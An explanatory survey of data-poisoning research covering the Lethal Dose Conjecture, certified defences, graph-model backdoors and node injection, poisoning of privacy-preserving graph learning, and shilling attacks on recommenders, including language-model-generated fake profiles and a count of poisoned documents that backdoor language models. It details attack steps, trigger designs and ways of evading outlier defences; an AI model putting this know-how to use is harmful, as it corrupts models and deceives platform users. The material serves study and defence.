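Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a rule for how many poisoned examples an attack needs. For a given test input, let *n* be the smallest number of clean examples the best learner needs to predict the label reliably. They conjectured that in a training set of *N* examples, an attacker can leave every learner guessing on that input by adding or removing on the order of *N*/*n* examples. For a million training examples, this is about 100,000 changes if ten clean examples are enough to learn the label, and about 1,000 if it takes a thousand.

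The argument behind it concerns two possible sources of data that call for different answers. The less often the sources differ, the more examples a learner needs to tell them apart, and the smaller the share of the training set an attacker must change to hide the difference. If the sources differ in only 1% of the examples they produce, a learner needs on the order of 100 examples to tell them apart, but an attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing about 1% of the training set.

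Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in three simplified settings:

- In bijection uncovering, the examples already fall into *k* perfectly separated groups, and the learner only has to find out which label belongs to which group. It needs on the order of *k* clean examples, and the attacker needs on the order of *N*/*k* changes.
- In instance memorisation, there are *m* unrelated inputs, and the label of one gives no clue to any other. Each input appears about *N*/*m* times, and the attacker only has to deal with the copies of the target.
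- In isotropic Gaussian classification, each of *k* classes is a round cloud of points, all with the same spread. An input almost as close to a second cloud as to its own takes more clean examples to learn and less poison to attack.

The last result fits the image experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which targets close to misclassification were the easiest to attack. For neural networks trained on real data, the rule remains a conjecture.

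Instance memorisation is probably the most relevant case for someone who publishes on the web. If a fact appears on only ten pages and can't be inferred from anything else, about ten pages that contradict it may be enough to cast doubt on it, however large the rest of the training set is.

The attacker in the conjecture knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove examples as well as add them. An ordinary user can rarely remove examples, so they might need more poison. The conjecture's count also applies to an attack on a single target. Suya and colleagues argue that the conjecture overestimates the power of attacks on overall accuracy, because different test inputs may need different poison and one poisoned set might not affect them all.

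### Deep Partition Aggregation

If the conjecture is right, one existing defence is already about as good as possible. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit the influence of each training example by letting only one model see it:

1. A hash function, a fixed calculation on the example's content, assigns each training example to one of *k* groups.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
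3. Every model votes on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding or deleting one training example changes one group, and so at most one vote. Suppose 50 models classify a picture, and 32 vote for cat, 13 for dog and 5 for other animals. At worst, a poisoned example turns a cat vote into a dog vote, which reduces the lead of 19 by two. After nine such insertions, cat still wins by 23 to 22, but a tenth could make it 22 to 23. The prediction is therefore certified against nine insertions, whatever the poison looks like. In general, the certified number is half the lead, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties, so it can never exceed *k*/2, where *k* is the number of models.

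More models allow larger certificates, but each one learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured the trade-off on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and the small photographs of CIFAR-10:

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy without attack | Insertions or deletions certified for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
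| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Digits are easy to learn from a few dozen examples, so the combined vote of thousands of small models is still accurate. On CIFAR-10, the developer gives up a lot of accuracy for protection against at most nine poisoned images, and one person could easily supply more.

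Each group needs about *n* examples for its model to vote reliably. A training set of *N* therefore supports *N*/*n* models. The attacker has to corrupt a fixed fraction of them, so the tolerance is of the order of *N*/*n*, the most that the Lethal Dose Conjecture allows. This means better use of data should give better protection. Wang and colleagues tested this by also training the models on automatically altered copies of their images, which made each model more accurate for a given amount of data. At similar accuracy, the number of certified changes roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on the traffic signs.

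*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each example to train several models. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that voting can also protect against backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on a model trained without poison.

### When a fixed number of poisons is enough

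By this reasoning, a larger training set should withstand more poison. But in experiments on language models, about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size tested. A simple counting model, meant only as an illustration, shows how both can be true.

Suppose *p* poisoned documents contain a trigger followed by the attacker's chosen behaviour, and *c* clean documents contain the same trigger followed by something else. A model that simply counts learns to associate the trigger with the behaviour at a strength of

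*p* / (*p* + *c*)

If the trigger is a string that never occurs in clean text, *c* is 0 and the association is 100%. The formula does not include the size of the training set, *N*, so adding another billion clean documents would not change the association.

If the trigger is an ordinary phrase, *c*, the number of clean documents containing it, grows with the corpus. For a phrase that occurs in one clean document per million, *c* is 1,000 in a corpus of one billion documents, and 250 poisoned documents give an association of 250 / 1,250, or 20%. In a corpus of ten billion, *c* is 10,000 and the association falls to 2.4%. The attacker would need 2,500 poisoned documents to get back to 20%.

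With a fixed number of poisoned documents, Deep Partition Aggregation gets stronger as the corpus grows, because more of its models are trained only on clean text. Suppose one million documents are enough to train a model that answers normally, and each poisoned document corrupts the one model trained on it. A corpus of 400 million documents supports 400 models, so 250 poisoned documents could win the vote by 250 to 150. With one billion documents, the attacker loses by 750 to 250, and with ten billion, by 9,750 to 250. In ordinary training, a single model is trained on all 250 poisoned documents, and if the trigger never occurs in clean text, no clean document contradicts them.

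The Lethal Dose Conjecture concerns the best possible defence, so a developer who trains one model on everything has no reason to expect it to tolerate as much poison. The counting model is too crude to predict actual attack budgets. It implies that one poisoned document is enough when *c* is 0, but a real model usually needs to see a rare pattern several times. Real models also apply what they have learned from similar phrases.

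### Certifying ordinary training

A developer might prefer a certificate for a single model trained in the usual way. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, February 2026) presents such a method. It writes the attacker's possible changes, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem. If the solver finishes, it has found the most damaging attack within the budget and proved that none is worse.

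So far, this works only on very small problems. The models had a single linear layer, the training sets had between 80 and 320 examples, and each run was limited to one hour. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver proved which attack was worst only for budgets of up to five changed labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. For larger budgets, the method gave a valid but looser limit on the damage. Each proof also holds for only one random seed.

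In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) use the fact that an infinitely wide neural network, trained in a particular way, gives the same answers as a simpler classifier called a support vector machine. For that classifier, they can use a solver to check whether any permitted change to the training data could flip a prediction, without following each training step. For a real network, which has finite width, the guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the network is wide enough.

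The certificates cover graph neural networks when an attacker makes limited changes to the features of existing nodes, as a user does by editing a profile. They also cover backdoors, where the attacker changes the test node too, but not attackers who add new nodes. In the main tests, every graph network had a higher certified accuracy than a network that ignored the links between nodes, even when the attacker could alter every labelled node. More links made the networks more robust to small changes but less robust to large ones. The computation needed for the certificates grows with the number of labelled nodes, and two of the real graphs had only 20.

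### Certificates against fake accounts

*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) does cover node injection. The attacker may add a fixed number of nodes with any features, but each new node can have only a few edges. The defence makes many copies of the graph, randomly deletes some nodes and edges from each, classifies the target in every copy and takes a majority vote. The fake accounts cannot affect the classification in copies where they have lost all their edges.

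Deleting whole nodes makes such copies much more common. Suppose an attacker adds ten accounts with five edges each. If the defence deletes each edge with 90% probability, all 50 fake edges disappear in only about 0.5% of copies. If it also deletes each node with 90% probability, they all disappear in at least 65% of copies. But the classifier then has to work with a graph that has also lost most of its genuine nodes and edges.

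Lai and colleagues report certified accuracies of 35% and 55% for two versions of their method against ten added nodes with up to five edges each. Even the better version leaves nearly half the nodes without a guarantee against ten accounts. Two existing methods that they adapted for comparison could not certify any nodes. One of these treated nodes as separate examples and did not limit the number of edges, so it had to guard against fake accounts linked to everyone.

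Edges may not be the best measure of the attacker's effort either. In *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can create fake accounts and links between them without limit. The budget *b* is the number of honest accounts linked to at least one fake account, since the hard part is persuading real people to connect. The platform's aim is to find the fake accounts rather than to train a classifier that tolerates them. It can investigate individual accounts to learn whether they are genuine, but each investigation is expensive.

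Bressan and colleagues prove that when fake accounts make up a sizeable share of the network, the platform can find most of them with a number of investigations roughly proportional to *b*. An attacker who opens a million accounts but connects to only 100 real people therefore gains little from the extra accounts. The result requires every large group of honest accounts to have far more than *b* neighbours outside it. In a network with large, nearly isolated communities, the platform may need to investigate many more members of a cluster to tell whether it is fake or a real community.

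## Experiments on graph models: added accounts, features and edges

Certificates for graph models put an upper bound on the damage that a given number of fake accounts could do. Experiments, mostly on four public graphs, show what particular attacks have achieved. In Cora (2,708 nodes), Pubmed (19,717) and OGB-arxiv (169,343), the nodes are research papers and the edges are citations. In Flickr (89,250), the nodes are images and the edges join images with shared properties. None of these graphs is a network of user accounts, so the "fake accounts" added to them are made-up papers or images.

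### Node injection step by step

To poison the model behind a social network's fraud detector by node injection, an attacker would:

1. Choose the victims, such as a competitor's accounts that the attacker wants the detector to flag.
2. Open new accounts.
3. Train a surrogate model on a copy of the graph, calculate how a small change in each feature of a new account would affect the prediction for a victim, and adjust the features accordingly.
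4. Choose which existing accounts to link to.
5. Wait for the operator to retrain the detector on a graph that includes the new accounts.

This can be written as an optimisation problem. Let *X* be the features of the new nodes, *E* their edges, and *f*_θ the graph neural network with weights θ. The attacker chooses *X* and *E* to

maximise the number of victims that *f*_θ misclassifies

subject to three conditions:

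- θ is the result of training on the graph with the new nodes in it;
- there are at most *N* new nodes;
- each new node has at most *D* edges.

The first condition makes the problem hard because the weights depend on the poison, so the attacker would have to train a whole model to test one choice of *X* and *E* exactly. Most attackers in these studies instead train the surrogate for a few steps, improve the poison against it, and repeat.

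Edges are harder to optimize than features because an edge either exists or doesn't. A new node in Cora with three edges has about 3.3 billion possible sets of neighbours. Sun, Wang and colleagues presented NIPA in 2020 as the first node injection attack aimed at training. To handle the many possible combinations, NIPA picks edges one at a time using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and reward which choice to make next. It also chooses the labels of its fake nodes, which few users could do.

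In much of the later work on node injection, the attacker adds nodes to a graph after training, when θ can no longer change, so these are test-time attacks and not data poisoning. Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) showed in *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* that one new node can be enough to change a victim's classification. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, made injected nodes resemble their neighbours, because defences can otherwise pick them out. Because both attacks act at test time, an ordinary user doesn't have to wait for retraining and may find them easier to carry out, but their success rates are not evidence about poisoning.

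### How a graph backdoor works

A graph backdoor uses injected nodes both before and after training. Before training, the attacker attaches a trigger, usually a small group of new nodes, to some of the training nodes. Most attacks also give these training nodes the label of a target class, such as "legitimate account". The model learns to associate the trigger with that class. After training, the attacker attaches a trigger to another node, such as a fraudulent account, and the model assigns that node to the target class.

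These attacks require more fake accounts than poisoned nodes. The triggers in the main comparisons below have three nodes each, so an attacker needs 30 fake accounts to poison ten nodes, and three more for every account they later want to disguise. Dai and colleagues poisoned 160 nodes in OGB-arxiv, which takes 480 trigger nodes. They then tested the backdoor on a tenth of the graph, or about 17,000 nodes, which takes another 51,000 trigger nodes.

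The UGBA experiments also compared the backdoor with two test-time injection attacks, TDGIA and AGIA. Against three defences on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, UGBA succeeded in 94% to 99.9% of cases, while the better test-time attack succeeded in 43% to 79%. However, UGBA's attacker could also change the training labels, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of poisoning the graph.

### From random triggers to hidden ones

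SBA, an early graph backdoor from 2021, attaches the same randomly generated group of nodes to every poisoned node. GTA, from the same year, uses a small neural network called a trigger generator to design a different trigger for each node.

Dai and colleagues found that both attacks need many poisoned nodes on a large graph. With 80 poisoned nodes in OGB-arxiv, GTA succeeded 37% of the time and SBA less than 1%. With 2,400, GTA reached 95% and the better version of SBA 86%. (Another table in the paper gives 71% for SBA under what appear to be the same settings.)

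Dai and colleagues also found a simple defence against GTA. Linked nodes in real graphs tend to resemble each other, but GTA's triggers often look nothing like the nodes they attach to. Removing the 10% of edges that joined the least similar nodes cut GTA's success rate with 2,400 poisoned nodes from 95% to 1%, and lowered the model's accuracy on clean nodes by only about one percentage point.

UGBA gets around this defence by training its generator to make trigger nodes similar to the nodes they link to. It also poisons nodes that are typical of different parts of the graph, whereas SBA and GTA choose them at random. With 160 poisoned nodes in OGB-arxiv, it succeeded 97% of the time without a defence and 93% when the defence removed edges between dissimilar nodes.

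UGBA measures similarity by the angle between two lists of features, which ignores how large the values are, so nodes with features (10, 10) and (1, 1) count as identical. Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, showed that UGBA's triggers do have unusually large values. They used a standard outlier detector, which learns to compress and reconstruct typical nodes and flags those it reconstructs badly. Removing the 3% of nodes it reconstructed worst cut the success rate of both GTA and UGBA to 0% on all four graphs. The success rate of SBA, which was not a strong attack to begin with, hardly changed because its triggers are based on the average features of real nodes.

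To avoid the outlier detector, Zhang and Dai designed an attack, DPGBA, that trains a trigger generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish trigger nodes from real ones. Ordinary-looking triggers are harder for the victim's model to learn, so the generator is also trained to make the model represent all nodes with triggers similarly to one another and to real members of the target class.

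### A backdoor without label changes

SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA all change labels. BA-Logic, the clean-label attack by Zhang and colleagues, keeps the original labels, so it has to make the model rely on the trigger rather than on a poisoned node's real neighbours.

BA-Logic first looks for members of the target class that a model trained on clean data finds hard to classify. It scores each node by

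*U* = (1 − *p*) + *H*

where *p* is the probability that the model gives the target class, and *H* is the entropy of its probabilities for all classes, which is highest when they are equal. With three classes, a node that the model puts in the target class with 90% probability, and in the others with 5% each, scores about 0.49. A node with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% scores about 1.69, so BA-Logic would poison it first. The model has less to go on for that node, so it is more likely to use the trigger.

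The trigger generator then adjusts the trigger until the trigger's nodes are together more important than the real neighbours by a set margin. BA-Logic measures a neighbour's importance by how much a small change in its features would alter the surrogate's prediction. OGB-arxiv requires a larger margin than Pubmed because its nodes have more neighbours on average.

The table compares the five attacks on Pubmed. All use three-node triggers, and a model trained on the clean graph is 85% to 86% accurate. A dash marks a figure missing from the papers' main results.

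| Attack | Sets labels | Poisoned nodes | Success without defence | Clean accuracy | Success after removing dissimilar edges | Success after removing outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | Yes | 40 | 32% | 85% | 22% | 34% |
| GTA | Yes | 40 | 87% | 85% | 28% | 0% |
| UGBA | Yes | 40 | 92% | 85% | 93% | 0% |
| DPGBA | Yes | 40 | 93% | 85% | – | 92% |
| BA-Logic | No | 100 | 97% | 86% | 98% | – |

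The outlier results for the first three attacks come from Zhang and Dai, whose success rates without a defence are up to two percentage points higher than those shown. That is why SBA appears to improve slightly.

BA-Logic succeeded 99% of the time on Cora with 100 poisoned nodes. With 200 poisoned nodes in each graph, it succeeded 98% of the time on OGB-arxiv and almost 100% of the time on Flickr. Clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of an unpoisoned model's. On a graph of 2.4 million products, the success rate was 84% to 87%, depending on the surrogate model.

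BA-Logic also defeated RIGBD, a defence that had cut the success rate of every other attack in the comparison to below 1%. RIGBD randomly removes edges and looks for nodes whose classification then changes a lot. This works when the attacker has given a node a false label, because the node returns to its real class once the trigger is gone. BA-Logic poisons nodes that already belong to the target class, so removing the trigger changes their classification little.

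Zhang and colleagues tested BA-Logic against many defences but report no result for the outlier detector that reduced UGBA to 0%. This gap matters because BA-Logic's similarity limit, like UGBA's, ignores how large the features are. BA-Logic may well work against the detector, but its success against the other defences doesn't show this.

They also designed four defences that discourage the model from relying too heavily on a few nodes. BA-Logic still succeeded in 79% to 95% of cases, but the attack became easier to notice. With one of these defences on Pubmed, clean accuracy was 87% without the attack and 67% with it. An operator who compared the new model with last month's would probably notice the drop.

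### Who sets the labels

Zhang and colleagues compare the assumptions behind 13 graph backdoors. Three change training labels, four change existing nodes or edges, and three do both. The other three, BA-Logic, ERBA and ECGBA, only add nodes. The comparison does not cover whether a real user could see the graph or would need permission to create a link.

The effect of label control is clearest at small budgets. The next table compares the original results for UGBA and DPGBA with those Zhang and colleagues obtained when the attacker could not change labels.

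| Graph and poisoned nodes | Attack | With label changes | Without label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 10 | UGBA | 97% | 15% |
| Cora, 10 | DPGBA | 97% | 18% |
| Cora, 10 | BA-Logic | – | 65% |
| Pubmed, 40 | UGBA | 92% | 64% |
| Pubmed, 40 | DPGBA | 93% | 56% |
| Pubmed, 40 | BA-Logic | – | 95% |

The experiments split the data differently, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But on Cora, UGBA and DPGBA drop by about 80 percentage points when the attacker doesn't control the labels, far more than the different splits are likely to explain.

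A clean-label attack also needs enough real members of the target class. Cora has seven classes, so an average class has about 387 nodes. Zhang and colleagues held back half of the graph for testing, which leaves about 193 nodes per class. Their main budget of 100 poisoned nodes is about half of those. The smaller budgets are more realistic for one person. With 30 poisoned nodes, or 90 fake accounts, BA-Logic still succeeded 92% of the time on Cora and 95% on Pubmed.

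User reports, which Dai and colleagues suggest as a source of false labels, can mark an account as bad but not as good. Attackers can sometimes predict labels they cannot choose, as in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. Someone who opens obviously abusive accounts can expect a service to label them as malicious, and could attach triggers to them without needing a false label or a stranger's help. To plant a trigger for the "legitimate" class, the attacker could open accounts that behave well and hope that the service uses them as examples of honest users. Neither approach lets the attacker choose the most useful nodes from a whole class, as BA-Logic relies on doing.

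It is hard to tell how much that freedom helps an attacker. Zhang and colleagues used BA-Logic's method of choosing nodes in six other attacks, still without allowing label changes. On Cora, the effect ranged from a loss of two percentage points for GTA to a gain of 22 for ECGBA. UGBA gained one point and DPGBA eight.

### Links that need consent

Zhang and colleagues say that attackers on a social network could easily register accounts and connect them to other users. Registering is often easy, but adding a friend requires the other person's consent. Following an account or citing a paper usually doesn't, and on a graph like Flickr, an attacker may be able to create an edge just by uploading an image with the right properties.

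UGBA's three-node trigger needs only one edge to the poisoned node, since the other edges join the attacker's own accounts. On a friendship network, poisoning 40 real users would therefore take 40 accepted requests. If one person in four accepted, the attacker would need to send about 160 requests. At test time, a fraudster doesn't need anyone else to accept a request, because they control both the trigger and the account they want to disguise. Someone who wants to harm a competitor needs the competitor to accept a link, unless the network allows one-way links.

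The benchmark graphs treat edges as undirected, so information passes both ways between connected nodes. A service with one-way links might instead describe an account only by the accounts it follows. A thousand fake followers would then have no direct effect on how the model classifies that account.

### Features that a user can set

The trigger generators produce lists of numbers, which the experiments insert directly into the graph. A real user fills in a profile, writes posts or makes payments, and the service computes the numbers from this activity. An attacker would have to find activity that produces the numbers the trigger needs. Some features, such as an account's age, can't be set at all, and others, such as the number of replies an account receives, depend partly on other people.

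*Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes TAGBD, an attack that works through text alone. The paper's example target is a forum that classifies users as normal or suspicious from their posts and interactions. TAGBD generates a list of numbers suited to each poisoned node and uses a language model to turn it into readable text. It then either replaces the node's original text or adds a short phrase to it. The highest success rates were 100% on Cora, 99.85% on Pubmed and 99.96% on ArXiv.

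TAGBD changes only text, which is easier for a user to control than a list of numbers, and requires no new links. It still requires much more than a user's access, because the attacker must alter the nodes that are hardest for a surrogate model to classify, wherever they are in the training graph. Forum members can edit their own posts and reply to others, but not rewrite other people's posts. The same limit applies to rumour detection, where the nodes may be posts by many different people. Luo and colleagues also let the attacker see the training graph and assign the target label to every poisoned node.

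### Knowledge of the graph

UGBA, DPGBA, BA-Logic and TAGBD all assume that the attacker can see the training graph but not the target model. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that anyone could collect much of the data on a site such as Twitter. A partial copy may sometimes be enough. When they hid some of the features from the attacker in BA-Logic or added errors to the labels, the attack's success rate fell but generally remained high. Hiding features weakened the attack more than adding noise to them did.

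A crawler cannot collect private messages, payment records or internal fraud labels. BA-Logic needs labels both to train its surrogate and to identify the nodes in the target class.

Computing power is a minor obstacle by comparison. Preparing BA-Logic on one high-end graphics processor took about two and a half minutes for OGB-arxiv and less than half an hour for the graph of 2.4 million products.

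The table summarises what each attacker needs. It includes *Devil's Hand*, an attack on privacy-preserving graph learning that requires much less knowledge.

| Attack | Labels | Links to existing nodes | Features | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA, DPGBA | Gives poisoned nodes the target label | At least one per poisoned node and per later target | Sets those of the new nodes directly | Training graph |
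| BA-Logic | Changes none | At least one per poisoned node and per later target | Sets those of the new nodes directly | Training graph and its labels |
| TAGBD | Gives poisoned nodes the target label | None | Changes the text of chosen nodes | Training graph |
| *Devil's Hand* | Gives its own fake users random labels | One per target | Sets those of its own fake users, within published limits | Published privacy settings |

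### Fake users and noisy data

Some graph-learning systems use local differential privacy, in which each user's device adds random noise to the user's data before sending it to the server. The server cannot reliably read any one person's data, but it can still learn by averaging over neighbours in the graph, because noise from different people partly cancels out.

This protection also helps an attacker. In one common method, the device turns a true value between −1 and 1 into a random value between −*s* and *s*, where

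*s* = (e^(ε/2) + 1) / (e^(ε/2) − 1)

A smaller privacy parameter ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 1, *s* is about 4. At ε = 0.01, it is about 400, so the server has to accept 400 as a possible report from an honest user whose true value is at most 1.

The attack in *Devil's Hand* exploits this by having fake users always report either the highest or lowest value allowed, chosen at random. It doesn't need a surrogate model, and the attacker knows nothing about the targets' features or neighbours. At ε = 0.01, honest reports are spread almost evenly between −400 and 400, so a fake user's reports have about three times the variance of an honest user's.

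Honest devices send a random selection of their features and set the rest to zero. The fake users all send the same features, so their extra noise accumulates in those features as it passes from account to account. The fake users also link to one another, so that the average number of links in the graph stays the same.

The experiments include three social networks: LastFM with 7,624 users, Twitch with 4,648 and a Facebook graph with 22,470. By default, the attacker targets 9% of users and has 0.8 fake users per target, or about 2,000 targets and 1,600 fake users on the Facebook graph. The table shows accuracy on the targets at ε = 0.01 for two common types of graph neural network.

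| Graph | GCN before | GCN after | GraphSAGE before | GraphSAGE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | 89.2% | 79.1% | 81.8% | 54.8% |
| Twitch | 61.2% | 58.4% | 61.8% | 56.5% |
| Facebook | 89.1% | 81.2% | 83.3% | 73.9% |

Across these networks and three citation graphs, accuracy fell by an average of 10 percentage points for GCN, 17 for GraphSAGE and 14 for GAT, a third type of model. The attack did more harm when privacy was stronger (smaller ε). In one comparison, the average loss rose from 3% at ε = 1 to 8.4% at ε = 0.01.

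The attacker's knowledge is realistic for an ordinary user, but the scale is not. Each target has to accept a friend request, so the default attack on the Facebook graph needs about 2,000 acceptances. *Devil's Hand* justifies this by arguing that people who want social influence tend to accept requests. The attack needs even more acceptances if the service suspends some of the fake users, as *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs* assumes. It also only makes the model worse for a large group rather than for a particular victim, and few users would have a reason to pay for that.

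The defences tested in *Devil's Hand* checked for links between dissimilar nodes, unusual communities and unusual features, and none of them clearly exposed the fake users. More specific checks might do better. With the noise method described above, every value from a fake user lands exactly on the limit, which almost never happens in an honest report. Hundreds of accounts that all send the same selection of features would also stand out. The attacker could respond by using slightly smaller values and varying the features, but this would weaken the attack. *Devil's Hand* also attacks a method whose honest reports take only the two extreme values, and checking for values at the limit would not work there.

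*Trust-But-Verify* proposes a defence called VERITAS that uses information from both ends of a link. Each user also sends the server a list of how much they trust each of their connections. A fake user can claim to be close to a stranger, but the stranger is unlikely to claim the same. The server looks for these one-sided relationships and removes the accounts behind them before training.

The comparison is difficult because these systems may add noise to hide friendships as well as features. In a standard method with ε = 1, a device has about a 27% chance of reporting each non-friend as a friend. In a network the size of the Facebook graph, an honest user with 15 friends would report about 6,000 false ones. VERITAS therefore tries to remove noise from both links and features after removing suspicious accounts.

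*Trust-But-Verify* reports that VERITAS defends effectively against poisoning and significantly improves accuracy on four real-world datasets, with several noise methods and types of graph neural network. How well it would work on a live service depends on how people rate their contacts. A user who accepts a fake account's request and marks every contact as trusted would give that account the confirmation it needs. The defence also suits friendship better than following, which can be one-sided for ordinary reasons, as when a fan follows a celebrity.

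## Experiments on recommender systems: fake user profiles

A fake account on a shopping or film site can often rate items without anyone's consent, whereas one on a friendship network needs other people to accept its requests. The site uses the ratings to decide what to show everyone else, so an attacker can promote a product without contacting the people who will see it. Researchers call this kind of manipulation a shilling attack. A push attack promotes the target item, and a nuke attack demotes it.

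### Why a few ratings can move an item

Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what people will like from the past behaviour of many users. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (Roy, Ding and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explicit feedback, such as ratings and reviews, from implicit feedback, such as clicks and browsing history. A rating can express dislike, but recommenders usually treat a click as mild approval. So if a system learns only from clicks, a fake account can lower an item's ranking only indirectly, by promoting its rivals.

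The simplest case is a site that ranks items by average rating. If an item has *n* honest ratings with an average of *m*, then *k* fake five-star ratings raise the average by

*k*(5 − *m*) / (*n* + *k*)

Ten fake five-star ratings raise an item's average from 3.0 to 3.33 if it has 50 honest ratings. If it has 5,000, they raise it only to about 3.004, and the attacker needs 1,000 fake ratings to reach 3.33. The number of fake ratings needed depends more on how many honest ratings the item has than on the size of the platform, since the average is calculated without the total number of users or products. Platform size still has an indirect effect, because more items compete for the same ten places in a list on a larger site.

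Collaborative filtering must also predict which users would like the item. Many recommenders represent each user and each item as a short list of numbers, called a vector. They score an item for a user by multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. In a graph-based recommender, an item's vector depends heavily on the vectors of the users linked to it.

Suppose the first number stands for thrillers and the second for comedies, and a film's vector is the average of its viewers' vectors. A film has two real viewers, both comedy fans with the vector (0, 1). Eight fake accounts with the vector (1, 0), which have otherwise watched only thrillers, then watch it. The film's vector moves from (0, 1) to (0.8, 0.2), and its score for a real thriller fan rises from 0 to 0.8. If the film had 98 real viewers, the score would rise only to about 0.08. The fake accounts'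 other viewing matters because it determines which real people the recommender treats as similar to them.

### Random, average and bandwagon profiles

A fake profile contains a rating for the target item and ratings for other items, called filler. Three long-established designs differ mainly in how the attacker chooses the filler.

| Profile | Ratings besides the target's | What the attacker must know |
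|---|---|---|
| Random | Randomly chosen items, with scores scattered around the site's overall average | The overall average and spread of ratings, which are easy to guess |
| Average | Randomly chosen items, with scores scattered around each item's own average | The average and spread for every filler item |
| Bandwagon | Top scores for the most popular items, plus filler as in the random profile | Which items are popular |

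The early study *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) described the random and average profiles. Many shops display average ratings and bestseller lists, so an ordinary user could build a reasonable version of any of the three profiles.

Extra knowledge does not always help the attacker. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested these profiles on two recommenders that learn from ratings, using three sets of Amazon reviews. Random profiles raised the target's predicted rating slightly more than average profiles in all six combinations. For books on one of the recommenders, the increase was 0.65 stars with random profiles and 0.62 with average profiles.

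All three designs produce unrealistic profiles, because few people's tastes look like a random sample of a shop's catalogue. Much of the later research is on producing profiles that look more like those of real customers, promote the target more strongly, or both.

### Profiles optimised against a surrogate model

As with node injection, an attacker who has a copy of some real ratings can adjust the fake profiles against a surrogate before opening any accounts. For each user *u* whom the attacker wants to reach, one common objective is to increase

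exp(*r*_target) / Σ exp(*r*_j)

where *r*_j is the surrogate's predicted rating of item *j* by that user, and the sum covers all items. If the target has a predicted rating of 3 and its only two rivals have 4, the value is about 0.16. Raising the target's prediction to 5 brings it to about 0.58. The objective therefore rewards overtaking the rivals, not just a higher rating.

*Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) applied this method to recommenders that also use a person's age, gender and occupation. Its generator takes these details from real users and produces ratings to match. A second network learns to tell the fake profiles from real ones, which pushes the generator to make them more realistic. Wang and Du added 50 fake users, with at most 36 ratings each, to MovieLens-100K, a set of 100,000 film ratings by 943 people.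 Before the attack, none of the five target films appeared in anyone's top five recommendations. Afterwards, the most successful target appeared in the top five for up to 61% of the users who had not rated it.

Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, gave the attacker only a random 25% of the interactions. The attacker trains a recommender on this sample to obtain vectors for its users and items, then trains a diffusion model on the vectors. To create a fake user, the diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a plausible user vector remains. The attacker guides each step with the vectors of the target item and of a real user who chose it. An extra term in training pushes the fake users apart so that they do not form an obvious cluster. The attacker then converts each fake user's vector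 into a list of items to click.

Qiao and colleagues saved computing time by not optimising the profiles against the surrogate's predictions. The fake users made up 1% of the total, or nine accounts on MovieLens-100K.

### Profiles built by language models

A language model can create plausible fake users without a copy of real users' ratings. In the attack by Gu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini receives the target item's title and category and describes people who might like it. Each fake user then browses the items the site shows, picks some that fit the description, and rates and reviews them. The reviews of other products mention qualities those products share with the target, in case the recommender also learns from text.

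Gu and colleagues set the number of fake users at 5% of the real ones. On the Amazon books data this was 172 accounts, but the average book had only about 12 ratings, so a typical target received around 15 fake ratings for each real one. If the site had ranked books by average rating, a book with 12 ratings averaging 3.0 would have risen to about 4.9. On the more vulnerable of the two rating-based recommenders, the target books appeared in the top ten recommendations for 19% of users.

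In that test, the targets again reached about 19% of users with much simpler profiles, which gave top scores to the most popular books and the lowest score to random ones. On the other recommender, the targets reached 5.5% of users with the language-model profiles and 2.0% with the simple ones.

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, used a language model to coordinate fake accounts as a group. After each round, the model checks how far the target has risen in the recommendations shown to these accounts, then assigns each account to promote the target, behave like a normal customer or do nothing.

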